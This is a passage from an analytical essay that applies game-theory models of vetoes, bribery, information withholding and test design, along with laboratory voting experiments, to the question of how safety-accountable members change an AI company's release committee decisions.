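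Li and colleagues prove that under every rule except the individual veto, there are circumstances in which all the members fight for the throne in every period. These circumstances may differ from one rule to another. Reducing the number of no votes needed to block a decision from four to two therefore doesn't remove the danger of constant fighting, which disappears only when a single no vote is enough.

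This result applies only partly to a release committee, because a member who blocks a release mostly protects strangers, while a council member who blocks a persecution saves his own property. A veto therefore helps only if its holder has a reason to use it, which accountability could supply. Even then, colleagues may vote yes more readily because they expect the veto holder to object, as in the unanimous committee discussed earlier.

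A later part of the model comes closer to varying the share of accountable members. It adds a committee of judges who review persecutions, and varies how many of them can never join the king's council. A judge who might become king has a reason to leave the king's powers alone. When the council lacks an individual veto, the judges prevent war only if enough of them can never join the council and persecuting one member of the elite does enough harm to the rest, including the judges.

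A release committee may similarly need members who have no hope of a senior job in management and who have something to lose from a harmful release. A member who hopes for such a job is like a judge who hopes to join the council, and this hope could cancel out some of the effect of making her accountable. Appointing one or two members who meet both conditions might still change nothing, because the effect appears only when there are enough of them.

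The council can also change its own voting rule, and the outcome depends on who may propose the change. If only the king can, a council without an individual veto becomes a dictatorship, with its members' unanimous approval. They expect to fight over the throne anyway, so each would rather fight for a more valuable one. If a council member makes the proposals, the council adopts the individual veto. A council that already has the veto keeps it, whoever makes the proposals. For an AI company, this suggests that the power to propose changes to the committee's rules could matter more in the long run than who sits on the committee at the start.

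Li and colleagues use the model to interpret European history, including England's move from frequent civil wars to lasting peace around 1700. Their interpretations are plausible, but they cover a few cases and don't test the model statistically.

### Reforms that stop halfway

A partial reform can have worse results than either no reform or a complete one. Krainin and Ramsay (2018) find this in *Dyadic Conflict* by varying the size of a country's elite. A foreign rival makes the country an offer, and the elite accepts it or goes to war. The rival, which doesn't know whether the country is strong or weak, can make either a generous offer that both kinds of country would accept or a stingy one that only a weak country would accept.

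The rival can offer public goods, which benefit everyone, or private goods such as oil money, which the elite divides among its members. Suppose each member of a strong country's elite needs one more unit of benefit than a member of a weak country's elite before agreeing to peace. If the rival offers private goods, the generous offer requires 5 more units than the stingy one when the elite has five members, and 10 more when it has ten. A larger elite therefore gives the rival more reason to make the stingy offer and risk a war. In a full democracy, the rival has to satisfy an ordinary voter who receives only public goods. One extra unit of public goods benefits every voter, so the generous offer again requires little more than the stingy one.

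This model doesn't show that adding accountable members would have the same effect as enlarging the elite, because nobody in it becomes more accountable as the elite grows. Krainin and Ramsay also describe their empirical support as preliminary. Their evidence comes from territorial disputes and mainly concerns how natural resources affect the risk of war between different kinds of government.

In *Minorities in Dictatorship and Democracy*, Samsonov (2025) keeps the members fixed and varies the number of votes needed to divide up a country's resources. For example, one ethnic group might have six votes and four small groups one vote each. If a coalition needs three votes, three of the small groups can govern together. If it needs six, the large group can govern alone and the small groups can't govern without it. If it needs eight, the large group must win over two of the small ones. The small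 groups therefore do worst when the requirement is in the middle.

This only partly applies to a committee where a few accountable members want to stop a release. A low vote requirement lets a small group pass its own proposals but doesn't help anyone block one. Accountable members benefit from a high requirement, because their colleagues need their votes and may agree to more testing in return.

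### Leaders who answer for weakness but not for attack

Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, come closer to the question of accountability by varying which mistakes lead to a leader losing office. In their model, two leaders each choose whether to attack or stay peaceful, and no committee votes. Each leader knows how averse he is to aggression but not how averse the other is. After both have acted, citizens support their own leader if they think he made the right choice given what the other did.

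A dictator needs so little support that he stays in power whatever happens. The leader of a full democracy needs the support of the median citizen, who wants peace with a peaceful neighbour but wants to resist an aggressive one, so he loses office if he attacks a peaceful country or stays peaceful when the other country attacks. The leader of a limited democracy can survive with the support of the hawks, who always favour attacking, so he loses office only if he stays peaceful when the other country attacks.

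The following example shows how this changes their behaviour. A leader gains 4 by attacking a peaceful country and loses 7 by staying peaceful when attacked. Staying in office is worth 2. Attacking also lowers the leader's payoff by an amount between 1 and 11, with every amount equally likely. The table gives the chance that each kind of leader attacks.

| Chance that the other country attacks | Dictatorship | Limited democracy | Full democracy |
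|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 54% | 70% | 66% |

The leader of a limited democracy is always the most likely to attack, because he never loses his job for attacking but might lose it for staying peaceful. The leader of a full democracy is the most peaceful when the other country seems peaceful, but he is more aggressive than a dictator when it seems dangerous.

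Each leader's aggression also gives the other a reason to attack. In equilibrium, at least one side attacks 84 percent of the time when both countries are limited democracies, compared with 67 percent for two dictatorships and 56 percent for two full democracies.

The paper's explanation of the hawks' influence is flawed. It assumes that hawks outnumber doves, who never favour attacking. But it also assumes that low costs of aggression are at least as common as high ones and that the median citizen leans towards peace, which together imply that doves outnumber hawks. The example avoids the contradiction by assuming that hawks have influence beyond their numbers, perhaps because they control the army. Baliga and colleagues mention unequal influence as a possible extension, and their main result about limited democracies still holds with it.

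The paper compares the model with records of military disputes between 1816 and 2000, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. It classifies governments on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, with limited democracies between −3 and 3. This group includes Britain before 1880 and Germany at the start of the First World War. The main analysis compares each pair of countries with itself at different times, so that permanent differences such as distance don't distort the results.

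Two limited democracies were more likely to start a dispute with each other than any other kind of pair. In one estimate, their chance of doing so in a given year was 0.75 percent. The chance was about 35 percent lower for two dictatorships and 95 percent lower for two full democracies. These figures are rough, because about 30 percent of the method's probabilities were below zero. With a different method, the reductions were 59 and 74 percent.

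The pattern was strong before 1945 and much weaker afterwards, when there were few limited democracies to study. It reappeared in a small sample from 1985 to 2000, but weakened again when the analysis covered only the 1990s. Baliga and colleagues tried 24 other definitions of a limited democracy and always found an effect in the same direction, though some estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The data therefore support the claim that limited democracies were unusually prone to conflict, mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but they don't show that this happened because leaders lost office for looking weak.

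The effect of accountability also appears to depend on the rival's type of government. When a dictatorship became a full democracy, its estimated chance of a dispute fell by about 90 percent if the rival was also a full democracy, but by only about 12 percent if the rival was a dictatorship.

Some evidence also suggests that fear of losing office can make dovish leaders more aggressive. *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022) cites a study by Carter, who found that dovish leaders barred from running again start fewer conflicts than those who still face voters. Hawkish leaders showed no such difference.

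### What partial accountability would mean for releases

When the model is applied to AI, an attack corresponds to releasing an AI model before testing is complete, and the other country to a competing lab. A board member who could lose her seat if the company falls behind, but who loses nothing if the release does harm, corresponds to the leader of a limited democracy. With the numbers above, she favours an early release 40 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 54 percent for a member who answers to nobody. She isn't safety-accountable, but a company might describe her as accountable, and an outsider counting accountable members might include her.

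The leader of a full democracy also differs from a safety-accountable member. The leader loses office for attacking only if the other country stays peaceful, while the member is penalised for a harmful release whatever the competitor does. A member who expects a penalty of 2 for releasing early and no penalty for falling behind favours early release only 16 to 34 percent of the time. In this example, being accountable only for harm always makes a member more cautious.

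Many board members probably face both penalties. The combination makes a member more willing to release early if

chance that the competitor releases early × penalty for falling behind > expected penalty for harm.

For example, suppose a member would lose 2 for falling behind and 2 if outsiders traced harm to the release, which she thinks has a one in four chance of happening. Her expected penalty for harm is 0.5. If the competitor has a 20 percent chance of releasing early, she is slightly more cautious than a member who faces no penalties. If that chance is 80 percent, she favours an early release 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the member without penalties.

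In the earlier example of executives who resent a delay, two penalties cancelled each other out. Here the balance also depends on the competitor, so the same member could be cautious one year and hasty the next even if her own incentives don't change. Two labs can also make each other hastier. If the person who decides at each lab is accountable only for falling behind, each lab releases early 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent if neither person is accountable for anything.

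This reversal comes from the kind of accountability a member has and can occur without a change in the share of accountable members. On a committee with majority rule and predictable members, the kind of accountability affects decisions only if it changes the pivotal member's vote. A company could still produce a reversal as the share grows if it first filled the pivotal seats with people who answer mainly to investors and later replaced them with people who answer for harm.

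Accountability to outsiders can also affect what members tell each other. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who are each accountable to voters and who discuss their evidence in private before choosing a policy. Some misrepresent what they know to persuade their colleagues to adopt the popular option. They are less tempted to do this in a larger group, because each politician gets less of the credit. In the earlier models of blame for individual votes, a larger group could instead become too cautious.

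Better-informed overseers don't necessarily solve these problems. Gilli and Li (2021) show in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* that a dictator may make worse choices when the people whose support he needs are better informed.

### Deals made before the vote

All of this assumes that members vote according to their preferences and that the votes settle the matter. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, gives reasons to doubt this. She argues that democratic leaders who want to use force spend much of their effort managing legislators, senior officials and military commanders. These people can obstruct a leader's other plans and tend to shape the public's view of a war, and they are few enough for a leader to deal with individually.

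Saunders's main case is President Lyndon Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Johnson had won the 1964 election by a landslide, and the public knew little about Vietnam, so voters alone don't easily explain the political pressure he felt. Elites could threaten his domestic programme, the Great Society, and Saunders argues that managing them was his main domestic political task as he escalated the war. Her article doesn't directly test whether elites mattered more than voters, and the case involves no single vote among a fixed group. Her later book, *The Insiders' Game*, extends the argument to American decisions about war and peace more generally, covering presidential advisers, legislators and military officials.

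If release decisions work this way, an accountable member could matter without holding the pivotal seat. Saunders notes that some members of an elite look to others for information or political cover. On a committee of five, a respected doubter might lead two colleagues to vote against a release with her, which would be enough to stop it if it needs three votes. Before the meeting, a chief executive who expected this might offer her a smaller launch or another month of testing. The committee could then approve the release unanimously, and its voting record would not show that she had made the decision more cautious.

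An executive who needs one doubter's vote to release a model might win it by giving her something she wants on an unrelated matter, or by keeping damaging information from the people she trusts. Putting a safety-accountable member in the pivotal seat would then make a release harder to get approved without necessarily preventing it.

Accountable members may also fail to act together. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that powerful elites in dictatorships often can't restrain the ruler because their interests conflict and they can't agree on when or how to challenge him. Weaker elites can sometimes restrain him better if they act together. On a release committee, one accountable member might worry mainly about cyberattacks, another about biological weapons and a third about fraud. If each objects only to models that are dangerous in her own area, three of them on a committee of five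 could lose every vote by four to one.

Voting models probably describe a release committee better than they describe a president's inner circle, as long as the committee's rules make its votes binding. A president can go ahead even if all his advisers object, but a chief executive who needs three votes to release a model has to win them. Who holds the pivotal seat therefore still matters, because that is the person the chief executive has to persuade.

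## Models in which management controls information and rewards

Managers who want a release approved usually know more about the model than the committee does. They write the briefings, and they may influence members' pay, reappointment or standing in the company. A stricter committee can therefore change how management acts before the vote.

### A chief executive who can stay silent

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. The company must choose one project. The chief executive knows which group of projects deserves attention and decides whether to tell the board, which can identify the best project in that group only if he does. The board then decides how closely to monitor him, which determines its chance of taking control of the choice. If it doesn't take control, it advises him and he chooses. He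 prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and he values being in control.

Independence in this model means that opposing the chief executive costs the directors little, so a more independent board monitors more closely. Accountability for harm would probably have a similar effect, because it gives directors a reason to intervene. An informed board also monitors more closely than an uninformed one, since it can do more good by taking control. Briefing the board therefore gets the chief executive better advice but makes the board more likely to overrule him. He shares what he knows if

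value of better advice ≥ extra chance of being overruled × net cost of being overruled.

The extra chance grows with the board's independence. If the manager values control enough, he tells the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level.

By the same reasoning, adding accountable members to a release committee can lead it to block fewer releases. Suppose the chief executive gets advice worth 3 to him if he briefs the committee, and loses 20 if it blocks a release. Each accountable member raises the chance of a block by 8 percentage points if the chief executive briefs the committee and by 2 points if he doesn't. The additional blocks from briefing then give him an expected loss of 1.2 for each accountable member (20 × 0.06), so he briefs a committee with one or two accountable members but not one with three or more. The committee blocks 16 percent of releases with two accountable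 members, 6 percent with three and 10 percent with five.

Adams and Ferreira's own formulas allow a similar drop. With the largest bias they consider, an informed board is five times as likely to take control as an equally independent but uninformed one. If the chief executive stops sharing information once the board passes half of the maximum independence, and the board has no other source, moving from that point to full independence cuts its chance of taking control by 60 percent.

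Outside evidence can reverse this result. In the same example, the fully independent board takes control more often than the half-independent one if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of learning the facts without the chief executive's help. It still gives him worse advice whenever it learns nothing.

The problem also disappears if the chief executive cares little about control, because he then briefs even a fully independent board. If he cares more, shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that he is willing to brief. If he cares a great deal, getting him to share information can require a board so weak that shareholders prefer a fully independent one, even though he tells it nothing.

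Some countries split advising and monitoring between a management board and a supervisory board. The chief executive can then share information with his advisers without helping his monitors. Adams and Ferreira find that greater board independence can hurt shareholders when one board does both jobs, but not when two boards divide them.

Mandatory disclosure would also work if directors could recognise and punish silence. Adams and Ferreira doubt that they usually can, because part-time directors may not know what to ask for and the chief executive may have nothing to report. A rule requiring the results of a fixed list of safety tests would be easier to enforce, since anyone can see when a result is missing, but it wouldn't help much with a worrying fault that an engineer found by accident.

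Comparing independent boards with friendly ones wouldn't show how often chief executives withhold information. Companies may choose friendly directors because their chief executives tend to withhold it. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey that many studies of boards don't separate the effects of a board's membership from the reasons companies chose those members.

### Evidence built to meet a member's bar

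Management may also shape what the committee learns by choosing which tests to run. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models a lobbyist who wants a committee to approve a policy whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist chooses a test and must publish the result. Members can then pay to investigate privately before they vote.

Suppose management has the lobbyist's role, a single member decides, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the member approves release only when she is at least 80 percent sure the model is safe, management does best with a test that passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as possible while still leaving her 80 percent sure after a pass. Out of 100 safe models and 100 dangerous ones, all the safe ones and 25 of the dangerous ones can pass, because 100 is 80 percent of 125. Management gains nothing from a test that could make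 her 99 percent sure. If she requires 90 percent, only 11 dangerous models can pass.

On a committee whose members rely on this evidence, management has to convince as many members as the voting rule requires. Suppose a committee has five members, and ordinary members vote yes if they are at least 80 percent sure a model is safe, while accountable members must be at least 90 percent sure. If all five must vote yes, the first accountable member cuts the share of dangerous models that get released from 25 to 11 percent, and adding more has no further effect. If three votes are enough, one or two accountable members change nothing, because management can design its tests to convince three ordinary members. A third accountable member cuts the share to 11 percent, and a fourth and fifth have no further effect.

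Management makes sure that all safe models pass, so the higher bar doesn't cause the committee to refuse any of them, unlike in the earlier voting models. Everyone also sees the same evidence, so members learn nothing extra from the first accountable member's yes vote. Her presence therefore doesn't make a unanimous committee more dangerous, whereas it did when members had private signals.

Akkar proves that letting the most demanding member decide alone is at least as good as any other voting rule. It produces no more false approvals or false refusals than any alternative, and no member has to put more effort into investigating. The most demanding member is the one who would need the highest probability of safety to approve without investigating further, if she decided alone. This probability can be higher than her bar, especially if she can investigate easily. Management prefers to give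 her enough evidence that she doesn't investigate, so her ability to investigate improves the evidence she gets even if she never investigates.

Evidence that satisfies her would satisfy any committee, so management can get at least as many approvals under any other rule. But she already approves every safe model, so any additional approvals must be of dangerous ones.

This argument depends on management being able to design any test it likes. In a counter-example, Akkar allows only two tests. One leaves members either 20 or 80 percent sure that the policy is good, and the other leaves them either certain that it is bad or 60 percent sure that it is good. If the deciding member must be 80 percent sure to approve, the lobbyist uses the first test, and she approves 80 percent of good policies and 20 percent of bad ones. If she needs to be only 60 percent sure, he uses the second, and she approves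 all the good policies but also two-thirds of the bad ones. Here the stricter member approves far fewer bad policies but also refuses some good ones. A member who had to be 90 percent sure would approve nothing after either test.

Akkar's model also requires the lobbyist to publish whatever he finds. A company that could run ten tests and show the committee only the best result would be closer to the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model who withholds information from the board. Akkar assumes, too, that members settle into the pattern of behaviour that suits the lobbyist best. Members who expected their colleagues to investigate might investigate as well, even after seeing evidence that would otherwise have satisfied them.

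### Promises to pay for a deciding vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) shows that bribing a committee can cost far less than bribing one person if the briber can see how each member votes and can make credible promises.

Suppose a committee of five needs three yes votes to release a model, and each member loses 10 if the committee releases it. The chief executive promises each member 11 for a pivotal yes vote and 0.01 for any other yes vote. The table gives one member's payoff.

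| Other members voting yes | If she votes yes | If she votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes is better for each member in every case, so all five vote yes and nobody is pivotal. The chief executive pays a total of 0.05 for a release that causes the members a combined loss of 50. If one member decided alone, he would have to pay her more than 10. Even if the members promised each other to vote no, each would gain by breaking her promise.

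The scheme fails if a release needs all five votes, because each yes vote is then pivotal and the chief executive must compensate every member, paying more than 50 in total. The scheme also requires members to believe that he could pay the large rewards if their votes turned out to be pivotal, so a reputation for wealth can save him money.

Making members accountable for the outcome doesn't raise the chief executive's cost of winning the vote. Suppose each member faces a further penalty of 10 if the committee releases the model, however she voted. She now loses 20 from a release, so the chief executive promises her 21 instead of 11 if her vote is pivotal. Nobody's vote is pivotal, so he never owes the 21 and still pays 0.05.

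Blame for a member's own yes vote does make that vote more expensive to buy, because she bears the blame even when the release would have passed without her. If the blame is as bad for her as losing 2, a promise of 0.01 no longer persuades her, and the chief executive has to pay her slightly more than 2. He needs four yes votes, one more than a majority, to ensure that no single vote is decisive, so he pays about 8 in total. Blame for individual votes can make members too cautious, as in the earlier model of drug panels, but here it makes them harder to sway with small rewards.

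If only some members face this blame, the first accountable member doesn't change the rewards the chief executive must offer to win the vote, because he can still get four votes from the other members for almost nothing. With two accountable members, he needs one of their votes and must offer a reward of about 2 for it. Each additional accountable member adds another 2 to the total.

Members who refuse all bribes and always oppose a bad release have a larger effect. With one such member on the committee, the chief executive can still get the other four to vote yes for almost nothing. With two, all three of the others must vote yes, so each is pivotal and he has to pay more than 30 in total. With three, he can't get a majority. Dal Bó notes that a stricter voting rule can make up for having fewer incorruptible members. If only one member is incorruptible but release requires four votes, each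 of her colleagues becomes pivotal.

Secret ballots also prevent the cheapest form of bribery, because the chief executive can't tell whose vote was pivotal. He can pay only for the outcome, so he must promise at least three members more than 10 each. But secrecy stops outsiders from replacing only the members who voted for a bad release. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret votes unless members face strong pressure from people who can tell good decisions from bad ones.

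In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) study bribes that depend only on the committee's decision. With such bribes, a larger committee is harder to buy if approval must be unanimous. Members who differ in how easily they take bribes offer more protection than identical ones, because the least corruptible member can block approval. In one example, three varied members can provide as much protection as nine identical ones. Requiring members to write a laborious report before voting yes also deters bribery, because each yes vote then takes a larger bribe. Threats are cheaper than bribes because the person making them doesn't have to carry them out if the committee approves.

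A chief executive seems unlikely to offer directors such exact terms, and would have to offer more if directors even slightly disliked voting yes. Ordinary favours such as promotions or bonuses seem more realistic. *Crafting Consensus* (Zápal, 2013) models a committee chair who uses them to make members more likely to vote yes. If one unit of favours guarantees one vote and the chair needs three votes out of five, a chair with three units gives one to each of three members and ignores the others. With only 1.5 units, spreading them equally among all five members gives a 16 percent chance of approval, compared with 12.5 percent if only three members share them. All members in the model respond to favours in the same way. If accountable members responded less, a chair with plenty of favours could presumably ignore them until they held three seats.

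### Boards that reject improvements

Members may also reject a change they all consider an improvement. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) models a board that votes repeatedly on whether to replace its current policy, as new alternatives appear and old ones disappear. Directors who care about later votes may keep a bad policy because it will be easier to replace than a better one.

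Suppose two directors must both agree to any change in a company's testing policy. The current policy is worth 2 a year, and a better one worth 4 is available this year. Next year, the only alternative will be either a strict policy that one director favours or a fast one that the other favours, with equal probability. Each of these is worth 3 to the company, but each director values her own favourite at 10 and the other director's at 3.

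If the directors adopt the better policy now, one of them will block any change next year, and each gets 4 a year, or 8 in total. If they keep the current policy, both will accept next year's alternative because even 3 is better than 2. Each then gets 2 this year and an average of 6.5 next year, or 8.5 in total. Both therefore vote against the better policy, and the company gets 5 over two years instead of 8. If each director valued her favourite at only 8, they would adopt the better policy.

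The same motive can lead a board to replace a policy or an executive with a worse one that will be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues cite Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive. According to press reports at the time, some people argued that a former chief executive still on the board would prefer a weak successor, to improve his own chance of returning.

In this model, a board can deadlock only if no majority of its members shares the same bias. Under majority rule, a five-member board with only two kinds of member always has such a majority. Deadlock could arise if two members were accountable for safety, two favoured fast launches and one was in between. If three of the five were accountable, they would have a majority and the deadlock would end. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a divided board when directors' biases are small, and with a like-minded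 majority when the biases are large. Deadlock also disappears if directors vote only once or care little about the future, so it is more likely to affect a company's lasting rules on testing than its decision on a single release.

### What happens if the committee doesn't act

Donaldson and colleagues' result doesn't depend on which policy applies when a vote fails. On a release committee, however, that default can decide whether the public gets the model. A committee that can't agree holds the model back if a release needs its approval, but lets the model out if the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

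The following table uses the voting probabilities from the first committee example, 0.8 for ordinary members and 0.4 for accountable ones. The committee has five members and needs four votes to act.

| Accountable members | Chance of release if four must vote yes | Chance of release unless four vote no | Chance that neither side has four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 99% | 26% |
| 1 | 57% | 98% | 41% |
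| 2 | 39% | 96% | 57% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 66% |
| 4 | 15% | 80% | 65% |
| 5 | 9% | 66% | 58% |

The first accountable member lowers the chance of release by 16 percentage points when a release needs approval, but by only 1 point when it goes ahead unless the committee stops it. Under the second rule, even a committee made up entirely of accountable members lets through two-thirds of releases. The default makes no difference when five members vote by simple majority and none abstain, because one side always has enough votes. It does matter if members are absent, ask for more time or can't agree on a question to vote on.

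The default also affects whether management gains by withholding evidence. Suppose that without any test results, members think a model is 50 percent likely to be safe. If they approve only models they think are at least 80 percent likely to be safe, management has to show them evidence of safety to get a release. If they stop only models they think are less than 20 percent likely to be safe, management can get a release without showing them any test results.

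The approval rule also changes how blame affects individual members. When a release needs approval, somebody has to vote yes and risk being blamed for it. If the release instead goes ahead unless members object, a member who fears blame can stay silent, and the chief executive doesn't have to reward her for voting yes. To make her more cautious, outsiders would have to blame her for failing to object.

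## Experiments with voting groups

In several of the models, accountability backfires because members vote differently once an accountable colleague joins. Voting records seldom show whether people do this, because outsiders don't know what evidence each member had. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenters hand out the evidence and know which decision is right.

### Voting against one's own evidence

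Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the jury model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence about which of two decisions, standing for conviction and acquittal, was right. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others a unanimous vote, and some could deliberate before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence.

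This roughly fits the theory. If each person's evidence is right 70 percent of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then under the theory, people whose evidence points to innocence would still vote to convict 31 percent of the time in a group of three and 65 percent of the time in a group of six.

The theory may have predicted group decisions less well because a unanimity rule magnifies small errors in predicting individual votes. In a group of six, the predicted votes lead to a wrongful conviction 19 percent of the time. If people voted to convict despite a signal of innocence 50 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, the figure would be 8 percent.

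The reversal in the unanimous release committee is also sensitive to small differences in behaviour. In the earlier example, the first accountable member leads her four ordinary colleagues to vote yes on 28 percent of bad signals, up from 19 percent, and false approvals rise from 1.5 to 1.8 percent. If her colleagues voted yes on only 25 percent, false approvals would stay the same. If they didn't react at all, false approvals would fall to 1.1 percent. The reversal therefore occurs only if ordinary members make at least 70 percent of the adjustment the theory predicts.

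Guarnaschelli and her co-authors varied the size of the group, the voting rule and whether members could deliberate, but not the mix of members. Their results suggest that people adjust to a voting rule. Adjusting to a colleague's standard for release is probably harder, because members must first work out how that standard changes the meaning of the colleague's vote.

### Talking before the vote

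*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules in groups whose members had either shared or conflicting interests. When members couldn't talk, outcomes differed significantly between the voting rules, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion made these differences much smaller and consistently led to decisions that served the groups' members better.

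This is evidence against applying the jury model's reversal to a board whose members talk before they vote. The reversal occurs because members have to guess what their colleagues know, and they have to guess less after a discussion.

A member might still hide bad news to protect a release she wants. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) lists Goeree and Yariv's study among several experiments in which participants told at least part of the truth even when they had reasons to conceal it. But hiding a test result from a stranger for a few euros is less tempting than protecting a product that a director's company has spent a year building.

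In experiments where sending messages was costly, the differences between voting rules returned, and communication stayed high only under unanimity. Adding an expert to the group increased communication but didn't necessarily improve decisions. A committee may similarly discuss less than its rules allow if directors have to read a long technical report before they can raise a useful objection.

### When one vote seems unlikely to matter

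In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one person agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups than alone. An earlier version of the work, Falk and Szech's *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, also reported that people were more likely to agree the less pivotal they felt.

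Far more mice died in the group condition, but much of that increase would have occurred even if people had behaved the same way in groups as they did alone. If 40 percent of people agreed in both conditions, 40 percent of the mice would die when people decided alone and 98 percent when they decided in groups of eight, because almost every group would contain someone who agreed. The share of people who agreed is therefore a better measure of how being in a group changed their behaviour.

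A person might refuse alone but agree in a group. Suppose she would get 10 for agreeing, while refusing would save a mouse, which is worth 25 to her. Alone, she refuses. In a group of eight, refusing saves eight mice, worth 200 to her, but only if the other seven also refuse. If each of them refuses with probability 0.6, all seven refuse less than 3 percent of the time. Refusing is then worth 5.6 to her on average, less than the 10 she gets for agreeing, so she agrees.

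Members who don't expect their vote to decide the outcome vote no in the models of drug panels, where a yes vote brings personal blame, and yes in the mouse experiment, where it brings a personal reward. In both cases, the personal consequences of a vote matter more to people as its effect on the outcome shrinks. The experiment supports that part of the theory, although it doesn't test blame. On a release committee, how such members vote would depend on whether they expect thanks or blame for voting yes.

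The voting rule in this experiment made harm unusually easy, because one person's vote was enough to have the mice killed. If killing them had required everyone's agreement, anyone could have saved them by refusing. Few companies would let a single director approve a release, so members of a real committee would probably feel more responsible than these results suggest.

### Paying members to look competent

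Renes and Visser tested the model in which concern for reputation leads committees to launch doubtful projects and hide their disagreements. They ran the experiment in Rotterdam in 2015 and 2023 with 282 participants, mostly economics and business students. Half formed committees of two, and the other half judged how competent the members were.

Each two-member committee chose whether to launch a project that was equally likely to earn each member 110 points or lose each member 120. Launching it required both votes, and rejecting it earned nothing. Each member had a two in three chance of receiving a signal about the outcome that was certain to be right, and otherwise received a random one. After seeing their signals, they could chat in private.

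When the members' signals conflicted, good and bad results remained equally likely, so launching lost 5 points on average. Launching also made the members look better, because outsiders knew that committees usually launched because they had two good signals. In some versions of the experiment, each member earned extra points equal to the average rating, from 0 to 100, that four evaluators gave her. The theory predicted that committees with conflicting signals would launch a third of the time if members earned these points and never if they didn't.

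In fact, committees launched about equally often in both cases. Evaluators rated committees that launched higher, as the theory predicted, so members did have an incentive to launch. When evaluators saw only the decision, launching raised the ratings of members paid for reputation by about 10 points, twice the average loss from a launch with conflicting signals. These committees would have earned the most by launching every time their signals conflicted, but they often chose not to.

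This is a weak test because the loss from a doubtful launch was small. Participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to vote for a launch when the signals conflicted. Committees whose members were not paid for their reputation may therefore have launched because members enjoyed the gamble, which would make an effect of reputation harder to detect. The results are still evidence against the idea that paying members for their reputation reliably distorts their decisions.

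Rewarding members for their ratings had a clearer effect on what they told outsiders. In half of the versions, members stated how confident they were in the decision. Evaluators saw "very confident" 71 percent of the time when members earned points for their ratings and 28 percent when they didn't. Statements of doubt fell from 8 percent to 3 percent with the rewards. The decisions and statements together also gave evaluators roughly 40 percent less information about a member's competence, by a standard measure.

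Members misreported their signals to each other less than 1 percent of the time, whether or not they earned points for reputation. They had little reason to lie, since they shared the project's gains and losses. On a real board, a director who wants to look competent may likewise speak frankly in the meeting and sound certain afterwards, so her public statements would not reliably show how divided the board had been.

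In every version of the experiment, committees responded to chances to earn more, but less than the theory predicted. If members of a release committee also respond only partly to an accountable colleague, the reversal under unanimity is less likely, because it happens only if members make most of the predicted adjustment.

The participants' reputations depended on looking competent, and the evaluators never learned whether a project was good. A safety-accountable member, by contrast, would face consequences only if people traced harm to a release. The experiment therefore shows how wanting to look competent affects a committee, not how fear of causing harm does.

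### Letting outsiders watch

Fehrler and Hughes (2018) studied committees whose members wanted outsiders to think well of them, and varied how much of the decision-making outsiders could see. According to Renes and Visser, transparency made the committees' decisions worse. Members shared information less freely in meetings and became unwilling to change their minds.

The result supports the view that publicity can damage discussion, but the setting made such damage more likely. The members studied by Fehrler and Hughes had no direct stake in a correct decision, as Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2021) note in *When Voters Like to be Right*. Someone who would suffer if a dangerous model were released has a reason to mention a worrying test result even if it makes her look uncertain.

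Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) ran an experiment with members who differed in ability and bias, and found that whether secrecy or openness worked better depended on the combination of ability and bias. A secret meeting lets able members admit doubt, but it also lets biased members hide their bias.

Fehrler and Janas (2021) compared consulting experts individually with letting them decide as a group. Experts gathered more information when consulted individually but combined it better as a group. A lab might get both benefits by asking committee members for separate written assessments before they meet. This could also discourage ordinary members from leaving the checking to an accountable colleague.

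### Answering for results or for methods

Psychologists have studied accountability much more directly, though mostly in people making judgments alone. In their 1999 review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

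People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view. A director who answers to a cautious nonprofit may therefore become more cautious, while one who answers to executives with a launch date may become less cautious. The models with penalties for both delay and harm predict something similar. According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, a director may also adopt her audience's view without examining the evidence more carefully, so one with a cautious audience could oppose releasing safe and dangerous AI models alike.

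People who learn that they will be held accountable only after committing to a position often respond by defending it. If a director voted for a model's training budget and learns only later that she will answer for its release, she may look for reasons to believe the model is safe. A company that wants her to be critical should tell her about her responsibility before she sees the first test results.

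Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished people who are accountable for how they reach a decision from those accountable only for its outcome, and found that the first kind of accountability usually led to better thinking. A safety-accountable member answers for the outcome of a release. On this evidence, she might set a stricter standard for release without getting better at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

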